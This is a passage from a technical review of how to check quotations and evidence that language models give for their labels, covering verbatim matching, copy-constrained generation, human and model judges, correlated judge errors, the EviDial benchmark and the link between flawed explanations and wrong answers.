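The guideline test was easy in one respect, because its designers wrote each question from a section of the guidelines and the answer was nearly always available to quote. Contracts seem to be harder. Nayakanti and colleagues found that the share of answers with entirely verbatim quotations ran from 48.7% to 77.5% across six systems. Yet for the three versions of a small model that they examined most closely, they located all but three or four quotations per version, even though well over a quarter of the answers lacked fully verbatim quotations. Most of the faulty quotations must therefore have been altered from real passages rather than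 invented, which is a good reason to try partial matching before rejecting a quotation.

The definition of a correct quotation matters even more in *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could reproduce a particular passage from a contract, scientific article or code file. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the requested passage exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56.03% on contracts, whereas 99.2% of its quotations in the guideline test were real. The two tests use different materials, but they also use different criteria. The guideline test checks whether the quoted words appear anywhere in the cited section, while the contract test also requires the right clause, with the right beginning and end.

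Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe two main ways models fail when quoting. A model can drift, replacing a word or character inside the passage with a plausible alternative, or it can run on past the end. Models also stop too early. When asked for the full procedure some researchers used to insert genes into cells, one model copied the first sentence but omitted the next, which said how they had treated the control cells. Matching the quotation against the source catches drift but not early stopping, because everything the model returned does appear in the source.

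### Systems that can return only real text

The surest way to prevent invented quotations is to have a program copy them from the document. The program numbers the document's sentences, asks the model which numbers support its label, and copies out those sentences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention one such system, LongCite, whose developers trained models to cite sentences by number. The model can still give the wrong number, but the reviewer will always see a sentence from the document.

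Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, go further and replace the language model with a small classifier that reads a question and a section of a research paper and marks each token as evidence or not. The program then returns the marked stretches. They call the result "hallucination-free", which is true in that the system can't invent text, though it can still choose the wrong text. On 100 pairs of questions and sections, the classifier's word-level evidence F1 against human-marked passages was 53.6 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the best language model they tested. Part of the disagreement is about how much to quote. For a single question, the annotators marked 92 of roughly 4,700 characters in one section and 1,447 of 1,902 in another.

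Another approach lets the model write the quotation but, at each step, allows only tokens that continue some passage in the source. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried a version of this on three small models. It scored 0% on contracts, where the models had to place the clauses inside a structured output like the one with separate fields for label and evidence. A simpler rule, which always copies the longest matching passage, also scored 0% on contracts because it couldn't detect where the clause ended.

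Their own system, CopyGen, intervenes more gently. Once the model's output matches a long enough stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes the words that follow in the source and checks them one token at a time. For each proposed token *x*, it computes

*margin* = *score*(*x*) − (highest score of any other token) + *b*,

where the scores are the model's own preferences for the next token and *b* is a small correction that CopyGen has learned from examples. It accepts tokens until the margin falls to zero or below. The correction can rescue a right token that the model ranked just below a wrong one, or stop the copying at a boundary that the model would have run past. Across the three models, CopyGen raised the average score from 51.9% to 70.3%, but on contracts only from 13.7% to 23.6%. Fine-tuning the models on examples of the task raised the contract score to about 95% without CopyGen. Most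 of the original contract errors were therefore probably about which clause to return, where to stop and how to format it. CopyGen also offers no guarantee, since the model goes back to writing freely whenever it rejects a proposal.

Forcing a model to quote only real sentences can hide a lack of evidence. If a model invents a passage because the document contains no evidence for its label, string matching will fail and alert the reviewer. A system that can return only real sentences may instead return an irrelevant one, which string matching can't detect. Such a system should at least be able to return no quotation.

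Even a relevant quotation can leave out what the reviewer needs. Claude Opus 5 said that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation from the guideline was real and covered the aspirin and the dose, but not the 12 weeks. In the same test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 98.0% of the model's claims came with a real quotation, but another language model, acting as judge, found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figure rose to 85.1% when the judge searched the sections that Claude had read for the missing evidence, so most of the shortfall came from quoting too little of sections that did support the claims.

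The program can help with this because matching a passage also locates it in the document. It can then show the sentences on either side without using the model again. Those sentences will often reveal a condition or exception that the quotation left out, though not one in a distant part of the document.

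## Judging whether the quoted evidence supports the label

Finding a quoted passage in the document proves that the quotation is real, but a reviewer also needs the decision rule to judge whether the passage supports the label. Suppose a model screens patients for a drug trial in June and quotes "Quit smoking last week" from a clinic note written in February. The note supports the label "exclude" if the trial excludes anyone who has smoked in the past twelve months, but counts against that label if the trial excludes only current smokers.

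### One passage, step by step

Suppose the model answers "exclude" under the twelve-month rule and quotes "smokes 20 a day" from the patient's record. The reviewer has six things to find out.

- Whom does the line describe? It may come from the family history and be about the patient's father.
- When was it true? A three-year-old note is no evidence about the past twelve months.
- Is any of it negated? The full sentence may be "He no longer smokes 20 a day", which leaves open whether he smokes five.
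- Did anyone withdraw it later? The next entry may explain that a nurse typed the line into the wrong patient's record.
- Is it enough on its own? This line would be, if it is recent and about the patient. "Prescribed nicotine patches" would not, because he may have quit long ago and still use them.
- Does the record contain contrary evidence? A note from the same month may describe the patient as a lifelong non-smoker.

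The sentences around the quotation usually show whom it describes, what time it refers to, and what it denies, but a correction or contradiction could be anywhere in the record. If a correction withdraws the quoted line, the label loses that support, although it may still be right. When two notes contradict each other, both remain as evidence, and the reviewer needs a rule for deciding which source prevails. Without one, she can only conclude that the record doesn't settle the question.

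When the quotation comes from a court opinion, the reviewer also has to check who is speaking. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested language models on claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Some of the false claims attribute the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. A real quotation from the dissent could make such a claim look well supported.

### Evidence that the quotation leaves out

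A judge who sees only the quotation will miss an exception elsewhere in the document, but one who sees the whole document may pass a poor quotation because of supporting text that the model never quoted. It is therefore best to judge the quotation alone first, then search the document for anything that overturns it, and record the two results separately.

In the test of clinical answers by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the judge saw only the question, the claim and the attached quotations. It could find full support, partial support, no support or a conflict. Claude Opus 5's 37.1% counts only fully supported claims, and including partially supported ones raises the figure to 97.7%. A developer could truthfully report either number as the share of "supported" claims.

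The search for contrary evidence takes longer, because it can involve the whole document. A reviewer can give the search to a model, but the model will miss some of the evidence. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether research articles correctly describe the papers they cite. They had GPT-5-mini pick out up to ten sentences from the cited paper that supported or were relevant to each claim. It found 50% of the sentences that human annotators had marked. When a model first rewrote the claim to remove everything the cited paper wasn't responsible for, GPT-5-mini found 64%. A missed sentence can leave a wrong label in place if it contains the only mention of an exception. Missing a supporting sentence often does no harm, since papers repeat their findings.

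### Three kinds of judge

The judge can be a trained person, an entailment classifier or another language model. An entailment classifier is a model, usually small, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It has no separate input for the decision rule, so the auditor has to write the rule into the sentence being tested, such as "The patient has smoked in the past twelve months."

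| Judge | Receives | Returns | Where it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained person | The rule, the passage and, if there is time, the document | A verdict, with reasons if asked | Overlooks details in long passages; fills gaps from memory |
| Entailment classifier | The passage and a sentence that it should establish | One of a few fixed verdicts, with a score for each | Does badly when it gets the wrong passages |
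| Language model | Whatever fits in the prompt, often the whole document | A verdict, with reasons if asked | Accepts passages that are on the right topic but make a different point |

People are the usual standard for checking the other two, but they aren't very reliable. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both judged whether a passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer, and they agreed on 56% of 6,742 pairs. Another person then judged a sample of the disagreements afresh, and agreed with GPT-4o in 51% and with the original assessor in 31%. If that person was always right, the assessors were wrong on roughly 30% of all pairs and GPT-4o on roughly 22%, not counting pairs where both gave the same wrong verdict.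 One person's judgments are weak evidence of which is more accurate, but they suggest that training alone doesn't make someone a reliable judge. The assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of passages, and had sometimes credited a passage with facts they probably knew from elsewhere.

People can agree more closely than this when the categories are clear. He et al. revised their guidelines through several rounds of practice, and their three annotators then reached a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

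The same study compared nine classifiers, trained on about 1,150 examples, with nine language models not trained for the task. Both sorted citations into accurate ones, minor errors and major errors. With claims and evidence prepared by people, the classifiers had an average macro F1 (the F1 score for each verdict, averaged over the verdicts) of 0.56, and the language models 0.57. But the language models ranged from 0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.75 for GPT-5-mini, so choosing one without testing it first is risky. The best classifier reached 0.62. The test set had only 144 citations, so small differences between models mean little.

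Better evidence helped the automatic judges more than better wording of the claim did. They averaged 0.55 with human-selected passages and about 0.43 with the worst automatically selected ones. Someone whose automatic judge performs badly should check the evidence it receives before replacing the judge.

Researchers can also train a language model as a specialised judge. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) did this for explanations of medical predictions, in which every reasoning step comes with a quotation from the patient's record. They had GPT-4o-mini insert five types of error into explanations and trained a small Llama model to detect them. For each step, the model returns the probability that the step is correct and the probability of each error type, and a clinician then reviews the doubtful steps. Such a judge may be much worse at finding errors unlike those GPT-4o-mini inserted.

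### Why language models score 97% on one test and fail another

Demir and Canbaz report accuracy of up to 97% for language models that read a full court opinion and decided whether it supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It found that frontier models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to legal authorities that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

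The two tests contained different errors. Demir and Canbaz used a language model to write their 3,396 claims and to make half of them false, for example by reversing the outcome of the case or swapping one name for another. A judge can catch many of these by finding the sentence that the claim contradicts. Their models did worse on claims that merely lacked support, where there is no such sentence to find, and worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the opinion never cited. An auditor who tests her judge only on contradictions will overestimate it, because when a model quotes an irrelevant passage, the passage is often on the right topic.

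More expensive models aren't clearly better at judging whether a citation supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 624 claims with links to web pages. One claim, for example, described a Taylor series as a finite sum and linked to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The models' F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error, even though the most expensive model cost almost fifty times as much per decision as the cheapest. Models with similar scores still made different mistakes, with some accepting too many bad citations and others rejecting too many good ones. An auditor therefore needs to know both error rates. If missing an error is much worse than reviewing a good citation unnecessarily, she should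 prefer the stricter model.

The number of possible verdicts also affects how reliable a judge appears. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that gives each claim in an AI-written legal answer one of four verdicts. Two law-trained annotators, who couldn't see the tool's verdicts, chose the same verdict as the tool only 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275. Often they and the tool agreed that a claim lacked adequate support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. That kind of disagreement is mostly harmless when deciding which items to send to a reviewer.

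### Several judges can make the same mistake

If one language model is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

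*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every judge errs on the same items. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation with independent errors, the panel was right about 94% of the time.

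All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, so an auditor shouldn't treat nine matching verdicts as near-proof. Unanimity is still useful, because the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where the models disagreed, and the auditor could have people read those pairs.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

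Thakur and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their disputed passages to a second language model, Llama 3.1. On passages that GPT-4o and the human assessors had both judged from scratch, Llama had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. An auditor who used Llama to settle those disputes would mostly have repeated GPT-4o's judgments.

### Judging the passage before seeing the label

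The person judging the passage should first do so without knowing the model's label. Thakur and colleagues also had assessors judge 4,165 pairs with GPT-4o's verdict shown to them, and agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72%. The topics were different, so seeing the verdict may not explain the whole increase. Cases where GPT-4o's verdict was full support and the assessor found none were about as common as before (6.3% against 5.9%), so the extra agreement came from fewer mild disagreements. Assessors seem to have overruled glaring mistakes but gone along with GPT-4o on borderline passages, where a second opinion is most useful. They saw a verdict on support rather than a label, but seeing a label would probably influence them in a similar way.

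It is better to give the reviewer the rule, the list of possible labels and the passage, and ask which label fits the passage under the rule. She can also answer that she can't tell. She sees the model's label only after she has answered. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think people are good at this. Five annotators predicted grammatical and other properties of languages from the evidence that a model had received, such as the properties of related and neighbouring languages. They agreed closely on these predictions, with a kappa of 0.888, but kappa was only 0.415 when they judged whether the model's explanation contradicted the evidence. The explanations were in the model's own words, which gave the annotators more to disagree about than a quotation would. Even so, predicting the answer from the evidence seems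 easier than checking the model's output against it.

Even when the label is hidden, reviewers know that the model chose the passage, so a reviewer who sees an isolated insult can still guess that the label was "remove".

### EviDial: correct labels without evidence

Labels can be right even when the document gives no good reason for them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, measured how often this happens when language models assess symptoms of depression from interview transcripts. Their benchmark, EviDial, contains 382 dialogues. The main analysis covers 343 participants and eight symptoms for each, which makes 2,744 pairings of a participant with a symptom. Xu and colleagues call each pairing a cell and assign it one of four evidence states:

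- absent, if no statement in the dialogue counts as evidence about the symptom;
- partial, if some statements count but don't settle whether the participant has it;
- conflicting, if the statements that count contradict one another;
- sufficient, if they settle the question one way or the other.

A statement counts only if it meets four conditions: it is about the participant, it concerns the period the clinical questionnaire covers, it addresses the relevant parts of the symptom, and the participant does not later take it back.

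Xu and colleagues illustrate the rules with sleep disturbance. A participant says that her mother can't sleep, which is about the wrong person, and that she herself had insomnia in college, which is too long ago. She then says she has slept badly this week, which would count, but she corrects this to last month. The evidence is therefore absent, even though she has talked about sleep four times.

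Under the rule about the parts of a symptom, one qualifying complaint is enough for "symptom", but "no symptom" requires the dialogue to rule out every relevant kind of problem, as do other labels that assert an absence.

Three language models judged the cells, and a statistical procedure combined their verdicts to estimate each cell's most likely state. The evidence was absent in 42.6% of cells and partial in 40.2%, so 82.8% lacked sufficient evidence. The combined verdicts contained no conflicting cells.

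Next, Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-Plus on 87 of the cells. A prediction was correct if it matched the participant's clinical score, with any score above zero counting as "symptom". They defined the unsupported-correct rate as

(*U* + *D*) / (*N* − *R*).

- *U* is the number of correct predictions for which the evidence is absent, partial or conflicting.
- *D* is the number of correct predictions for which the dialogue contains sufficient evidence for the opposite answer.
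- *N* is the number of planned predictions, including those where the model abstained or failed to answer.
- *R* is the number of predictions, leaving out failures, for which the evidence state remains unresolved.

With a prompt that only asked for the answer, GPT-5-mini was right on 52 of the 87 cells, but 42 of those correct answers lacked support. No evidence states were unresolved, so its rate of correct but unsupported answers was 42/87, or 48%. An auditor would probably care more about the share of correct answers that lacked support, which was 42/52, or 81%. Across the three models and four prompts, that share ranged from 69.2% to 96.9%.

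Making the models quote first didn't help, since they can't quote evidence that the interview doesn't contain. When the prompt required a decisive quotation from the participant and a check of its subject, period and scope before the answer, the unsupported-correct rate was 47% to 54%, compared with 48% to 49% with the simple prompt.

Another prompt told the models to abstain when the dialogue was insufficient. The rate fell to between 21% and 40%, but the models answered only 35% to 68% of the cells. Much of the fall comes from the formula, which counts every abstention in *N* but never in *U* or *D*. Among the remaining correct answers, 69% to 78% lacked support. The prompt mostly reduced the number of answers and only modestly improved how well the dialogue supported them.

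### How far the EviDial figures can be trusted

The 82.8% depends heavily on the mix of interviews in the benchmark. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of cells from the Chinese psychiatric interviews but only 1.9% of cells from the English interviews, which supplied 79% of all cells. The labels come from clinical scores, which can reflect information that never came up in the conversation. A language model had also reformatted the English transcripts, and Xu and colleagues had no independent check that this preserved their meaning. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to other material, where the document may contain everything the label depends on.

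A consensus of models determined the evidence states, with an average of fewer than two verdicts per cell. A simple plurality vote gave a different state in 13.3% of the cells where both methods produced one. Xu and colleagues also tested the judges on dialogues they had altered, for example by adding a retraction or a remark about another person. People recovered the intended evidence state in 80% to 92% of cases, while individual model judges did so in 4% to 28%. Technical faults caused some of the early failures, but the judges still missed the target after repairs.

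Xu and colleagues estimated that an earlier panel of five model judges, whose members agreed with one another 87% of the time, was worth roughly 1.4 independent raters. But their appendix shows that five raters who each make independent errors on 5% of items would score 1.38 on the same measure, because they are nearly always right and so nearly always agree. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judges' errors are related. Kohli's estimate avoids this problem by correlating the judges' errors instead of their verdicts.

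The best evidence for the main result is a human check. Two annotators labelled 120 cells without seeing the models' verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The combined model verdict matched the human labels in 76.5% of cells. When Xu and colleagues rescored the predictions that overlapped with this sample against the human labels, an average of 79.1% of the correct ones lacked support, compared with 81.8% under the models' verdicts. Errors in the combined verdict therefore don't seem to have created the gap. But the predictions came from at most 87 cells, three lightweight models and a single run of each prompt, which is too little to rank the models or the prompts.

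A more serious problem is that no cell was classified as having sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so a correct "no symptom" could never count as supported, even if the participant had denied the symptom. This is partly because the rule for negative answers is strict and partly because the judges missed sufficient denials. When Xu and colleagues inserted denials that should have been sufficient, Gemini marked 10 of 16 as sufficient and Claude none of 5. In the main collection, the plurality vote marked six denials as sufficient, but the statistical procedure reclassified all six.

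The cells where the clinical score indicates a symptom are a fairer test, and 76.0% of them lacked sufficient evidence. That is lower than 82.8% but still a large majority, so the treatment of denials doesn't fully explain the shortage of evidence. The range of 69.2% to 96.9% for the models' correct answers is harder to interpret, because it covers both "symptom" and "no symptom" answers, and only the "symptom" answers could have been counted as supported.

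EviDial also judges the whole transcript rather than the passage a model cites. A model cannot quote sufficient evidence from a transcript that lacks it, but it may still quote badly from one that has plenty. An unsupported label may also be correct. Going by the models' own verdicts about the evidence, a reviewer who sent back every unsupported label would have sent back 42 of the 52 labels that GPT-5-mini got right.

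## What flawed evidence says about the label

A reviewer who finds flawed evidence can't assume that the label is more likely to be wrong when deciding whether to reopen the case. Xu and colleagues report that in EviDial, only 8 of the 42 cells that all three models labelled correctly had sufficient evidence for the label.

Researchers have looked for the connection both by judging explanations themselves and by having a program compare the cited evidence with human-marked evidence.

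### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a document has ten sentences and annotators marked sentences 3, 4 and 7 as the basis of the correct label. The model cites sentences 4, 7, 8 and 9. Two of its four sentences are marked, so its evidence precision is 2/4, or 0.50. It cited two of the three marked sentences, so its evidence recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57.

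The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model can't get a good F1 by citing everything. If it had cited all ten sentences, recall would be 1 and precision 0.30. Their ordinary average would be 0.65, but F1 would be 0.46.

Recall is 0/0 when the annotators marked nothing, as they would if the document didn't mention the matter. If the model also cites nothing, precision is 0/0 too. Whoever writes the scoring program has to choose values for these cases. A common choice is an F1 of 1 if the annotators' and the model's lists are both empty, and 0 if only one is. This choice may account for a large part of one of the main published results.

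### Invented facts and wrong answers

Ye and Durrett ran their experiment in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family, which are long out of date. It is still a good worked example because readers can calculate the error signal from the published figures.

Ye and Durrett took their main questions from an adversarial version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with those two paragraphs and two decoys. The model, InstructGPT, wrote an explanation and then an answer. Ye and Durrett read all 250 explanations and judged whether each was factual, meaning correctly grounded in the paragraphs. On the 100 explanations they both judged, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85.

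One question was how many chapters a manga artist's most famous series has. The text gives 24 for that series, and a decoy gives 64 for another. InstructGPT wrote in its explanation that the famous series has 64 chapters and answered 64, so the explanation was nonfactual and the answer was wrong. Another question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT correctly explained that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but then wrongly answered Atzerodt.

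Of InstructGPT's 250 answers, 155 (62.0%) were right and 199 (79.6%) had factual explanations. The two matched in 200 cases (80.0%), meaning that a right answer had a factual explanation or a wrong answer had a nonfactual one. Adding these three counts includes every right answer with a factual explanation three times and every other answer once, so there were (155 + 199 + 200 − 250) / 2 = 152 right answers with factual explanations. The remaining answers were 3 right answers with nonfactual explanations, 47 wrong answers with factual explanations and 48 wrong answers with nonfactual explanations.

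| | Factual explanation | Nonfactual explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 152 | 3 | 155 |
| **Wrong answer** | 47 | 48 | 95 |

Across all answers, the odds of an error are 95 to 155, or about 0.6 to 1. Among answers with nonfactual explanations, they are 48 to 3, or 16 to 1, so a nonfactual explanation multiplies the odds of an error by about 26. A factual explanation is much less informative, because it only about doubles the odds that the answer is right, from 1.6 to 1 (155 to 95) to 3.2 to 1 (152 to 47).

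The difference arises because nearly all right answers had factual explanations, but so did half of the wrong ones. With a signal like this, an auditor can be fairly confident that a bad explanation means a wrong answer, but much less confident that a good explanation means a right one.

The figure of 26 depends on just three right answers with nonfactual explanations. If there had been six, the figure would have been about 13. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 26 runs from 8 to 81.

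The strength of the signal also depends on the task, the model and the order of the output. Ye and Durrett ran a second test on short artificial texts, where every explanation should consist of two sentences from the text. The same arithmetic gives the following for their other results.

| Task | Model | Order | Nonfactual among wrong answers | Nonfactual among right answers | Odds of error, if nonfactual | Odds of being right, if factual |
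|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | Explanation first | 48 of 95 | 3 of 155 | × 26 | × 2.0 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | Answer first | 68 of 115 | 9 of 135 | × 8.9 | × 2.3 |
| Artificial texts | InstructGPT | Answer first | 104 of 113 | 17 of 137 | × 7.4 | × 11 |
| Artificial texts | text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 17 of 35 | 4 of 215 | × 26 | × 1.9 |

The last row is mildly encouraging. Text-davinci-002 was the strongest of the four models and got 86% of these answers right, but a nonfactual explanation was still a strong sign that the answer was wrong. However, the artificial texts are very simple, and the row includes only 35 wrong answers.

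### The same signal when errors are rare

Ye and Durrett deliberately made their HotpotQA test hard by running a model on 1,000 questions, then picking 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had got wrong. Few organisations would deploy a system that is wrong almost 40% of the time, so an auditor can learn little about her own system from the finding that 94% of nonfactual explanations came with wrong answers. She can learn more from how often each kind of answer had a nonfactual explanation, which was 50.5% for wrong answers and 1.9% for right ones.

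The next table applies those two rates to 1,000 decisions, where the reviewer reopens every case with a nonfactual explanation. The calculation depends on the rates for InstructGPT on HotpotQA also holding for a different model and task, which nobody has shown.

| Accuracy of the labels | Wrong labels | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of reopened cases that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
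| 62% | 380 | 192 | 12 | 94% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 18 | 58% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 19 | 21% |

At 95% accuracy, the reviewer reopens a little over 40 cases and finds about 25 of the 50 errors. If she had reopened the same number at random, she would have found about two. Correcting these 25 or so errors raises accuracy to about 97.5%, but the other 25 remain uncorrected, with explanations that look sound.

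At 99% accuracy, most of the reopened cases are false alarms, even though the explanations are just as informative as before. The false-alarm rate matters more as the labels improve because nearly all the labels are then correct. With the rates from the answer-first prompt, the reviewer would catch about 30 of the 50 errors at 95% accuracy, but would also raise 63 false alarms.

In practice the rates probably won't stay the same. A model that is right 95% of the time no longer makes the easy mistakes, and it may write better explanations for the mistakes it still makes.

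### What changes when the explanation is a quotation

A real quotation is automatically factual, so once an auditor has rejected invented quotations, checking factuality gives her no further information about the label. She still has to check whether the label follows from the quotation, which is close to what Ye and Durrett call consistency.

When the explanation came first, 91.2% of the HotpotQA explanations were judged consistent. Consistency matched the correctness of the answer in 68.4% of cases, which implies that 19 of the 95 wrong answers had inconsistent explanations, compared with only 3 of the 155 right ones. An inconsistent explanation was a strong sign of an error, multiplying the odds by about 10, but only a fifth of the errors had one. For 1,000 answers at 95% accuracy, checking consistency alone would catch about 10 of the 50 errors and raise about 18 false alarms.

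A system that quotes might do better than this, because a model that would have invented a fact may have to quote something that plainly doesn't support its label. The reviewer would then see the flaw when checking support. In the manga case, the model would have to quote either the right number or a sentence about the wrong series.

A consistency check is also useless if the model always passes it. *READER* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its verdict. In every example its developers checked, the explanation agreed with the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. Explanations of wrong verdicts did show weaker alignment and more uncertainty, but a consistency check alone would not have identified any of the wrong verdicts.

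### Replacing the human judge with a program

Ye and Durrett also tried to use the signal without a human reader. This was easy for the artificial texts, because a program could look for the explanation's two sentences in the text. The program went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and chose the first whose explanation was factual. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Explanations of the HotpotQA answers reword the source, so the program had to estimate factuality from shared words. It scored each sentence of an explanation by the largest share of its words that appeared in any single paragraph of the source. The explanation then received the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, because one invented sentence makes the whole explanation nonfactual.

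A calibrator, a small model that adjusts another model's confidence, combined this score with the probability InstructGPT gave its answer. The test measured InstructGPT's accuracy as it answered more and more questions, starting with those it was most confident about, and averaged the results. Trained on 64 labelled examples, the calibrator raised this average from 64.4 to 68.8. A calibrator that used another language model's representation of the text instead of the explanation reached 66.1.

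On e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the calibrator raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5% with 128 labelled examples. A calibrator that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so the explanations accounted for only about three points of the gain. They added nothing when the calibrator was given only 32 labelled examples.

Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal of whether an explanation is correct. It can't show whether a quotation supports the label, because a real quotation always overlaps completely with its source. A calibrator for quoted evidence would need an entailment classifier or another language model to score that support, and would be only as reliable as those scores.

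### Evidence scores for right and wrong labels

Elbakian and Carton, the main source on quotations, compared the passages that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro cited with the passages humans had marked, and averaged the scores separately for right and wrong labels. These are GPT-4's results when it gave its evidence first.

| Dataset | Right labels | Evidence F1 | Wrong labels | Evidence F1 | Difference |
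|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 223 | 0.85 | 77 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| SciFact | 249 | 0.76 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Evidence Inference | 159 | 0.62 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| MultiRC | 253 | 0.71 | 41 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| HealthFC | 199 | 0.37 | 55 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

All differences except HealthFC's are statistically significant. Elbakian and Carton conclude that wrong labels and wrong evidence are highly correlated for most datasets, which they consider promising for auditing.

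The table leaves out Gemini because some of its averages can't be right. On Evidence Inference, when Gemini's label is correct, its evidence has an average F1 of 0.83, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.61. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so average F1 can't exceed both average precision and average recall if all three averages cover the same items and follow the same rules. Gemini's scores on HealthFC have the same fault, but GPT-4's scores do not.

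GPT-4's averages are also incomplete because they omit the outputs without any valid quotation, including the 121 on Evidence Inference. Evidence consisting entirely of invented quotations is about as bad as evidence can be, so the comparison excludes the cases where a link between bad evidence and wrong labels might be clearest. Elbakian and Carton don't report how many of the omitted labels were wrong.

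Averages also don't show how well a reviewer could sort individual cases. On HealthFC, even the right labels had an average evidence F1 of only 0.37. A reviewer who reopened every case scoring below 0.5 would probably reopen most of the right labels along with the wrong ones.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

WikiAttack and SciFact, the two datasets with by far the largest differences, also have some correct labels with no marked evidence. According to *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), every SciFact item whose correct label is "no information" has an empty evidence field by construction. In WikiAttack, annotators marked passages only in comments that contain an attack.

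With the usual scoring rule, most kinds of wrong label on SciFact then get an F1 of zero automatically:

- If the correct label is "no information" and the model answers "supported", anything it quotes is unmarked, so F1 is zero.
- If the correct label is "supported" and the model answers "no information" with an empty list, it has missed all the marked evidence, so F1 is zero. The gene-expression example was an error of this type, except that the correct label was "contradicted".
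- If the model confuses "supported" with "contradicted", F1 can be anything.

A correct "no information" label with an empty evidence list gets a perfect score, so the evidence score on these datasets largely measures whether the label was right.

Elbakian and Carton don't say how they scored empty lists, but their averages suggest that the scoring program gave a recall of 1 whenever the annotators had marked nothing, because the model hadn't missed anything. For GPT-4's wrong labels on SciFact, evidence recall was 0.75 and precision was 0.12. Without such a rule, these averages would mean that GPT-4 found most of the marked evidence but quoted around six times as much text as the annotators had marked, which is hard to believe given its precision of 0.84 on right labels. WikiAttack shows the same pattern, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.18 for wrong labels.

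Under that rule, the SciFact averages would make sense if about 32 of the 50 wrong labels were for abstracts with no marked evidence. Those 32 would each have an F1 of zero, and the other 18 would average about 0.31. The right labels need a similar correction. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) counts 112 of the 300 claims in SciFact's development set as lacking sufficient information. If Elbakian and Carton's sample had the same mix, about 80 of the 249 right labels would have perfect scores for quoting nothing, and the other 169 would average about 0.65.

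| SciFact, GPT-4 | Right labels | Wrong labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Estimate for items with marked evidence | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

On this estimate, scoring produces about half of the gap, but it could produce all of it. Elbakian and Carton class 12 of the 50 wrong labels as having low evidence recall. If GPT-4 wrongly answered "no information" and quoted nothing in those 12 cases, only six wrong labels would remain where the annotators had marked evidence and GPT-4 had quoted something. Those six would have an average F1 of about 0.92, which is higher than the average for the right labels. Six items are too few to show anything about GPT-4, but the published averages are consistent with the SciFact quotations carrying no sign of error beyond what the scoring produces.

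The automatic zeros are deserved in the sense that, if nothing in an abstract bears on a claim, any quotation offered to support the claim is bad evidence. A careful reviewer could notice this, but F1 doesn't measure whether she would. The program gives a zero because it has the annotators' marks, while the reviewer sees only a passage that is probably on the right topic, and both people and models often accept such passages. If she already knew that nothing in the abstract bears on the claim, she would know the label and wouldn't need the quotation.

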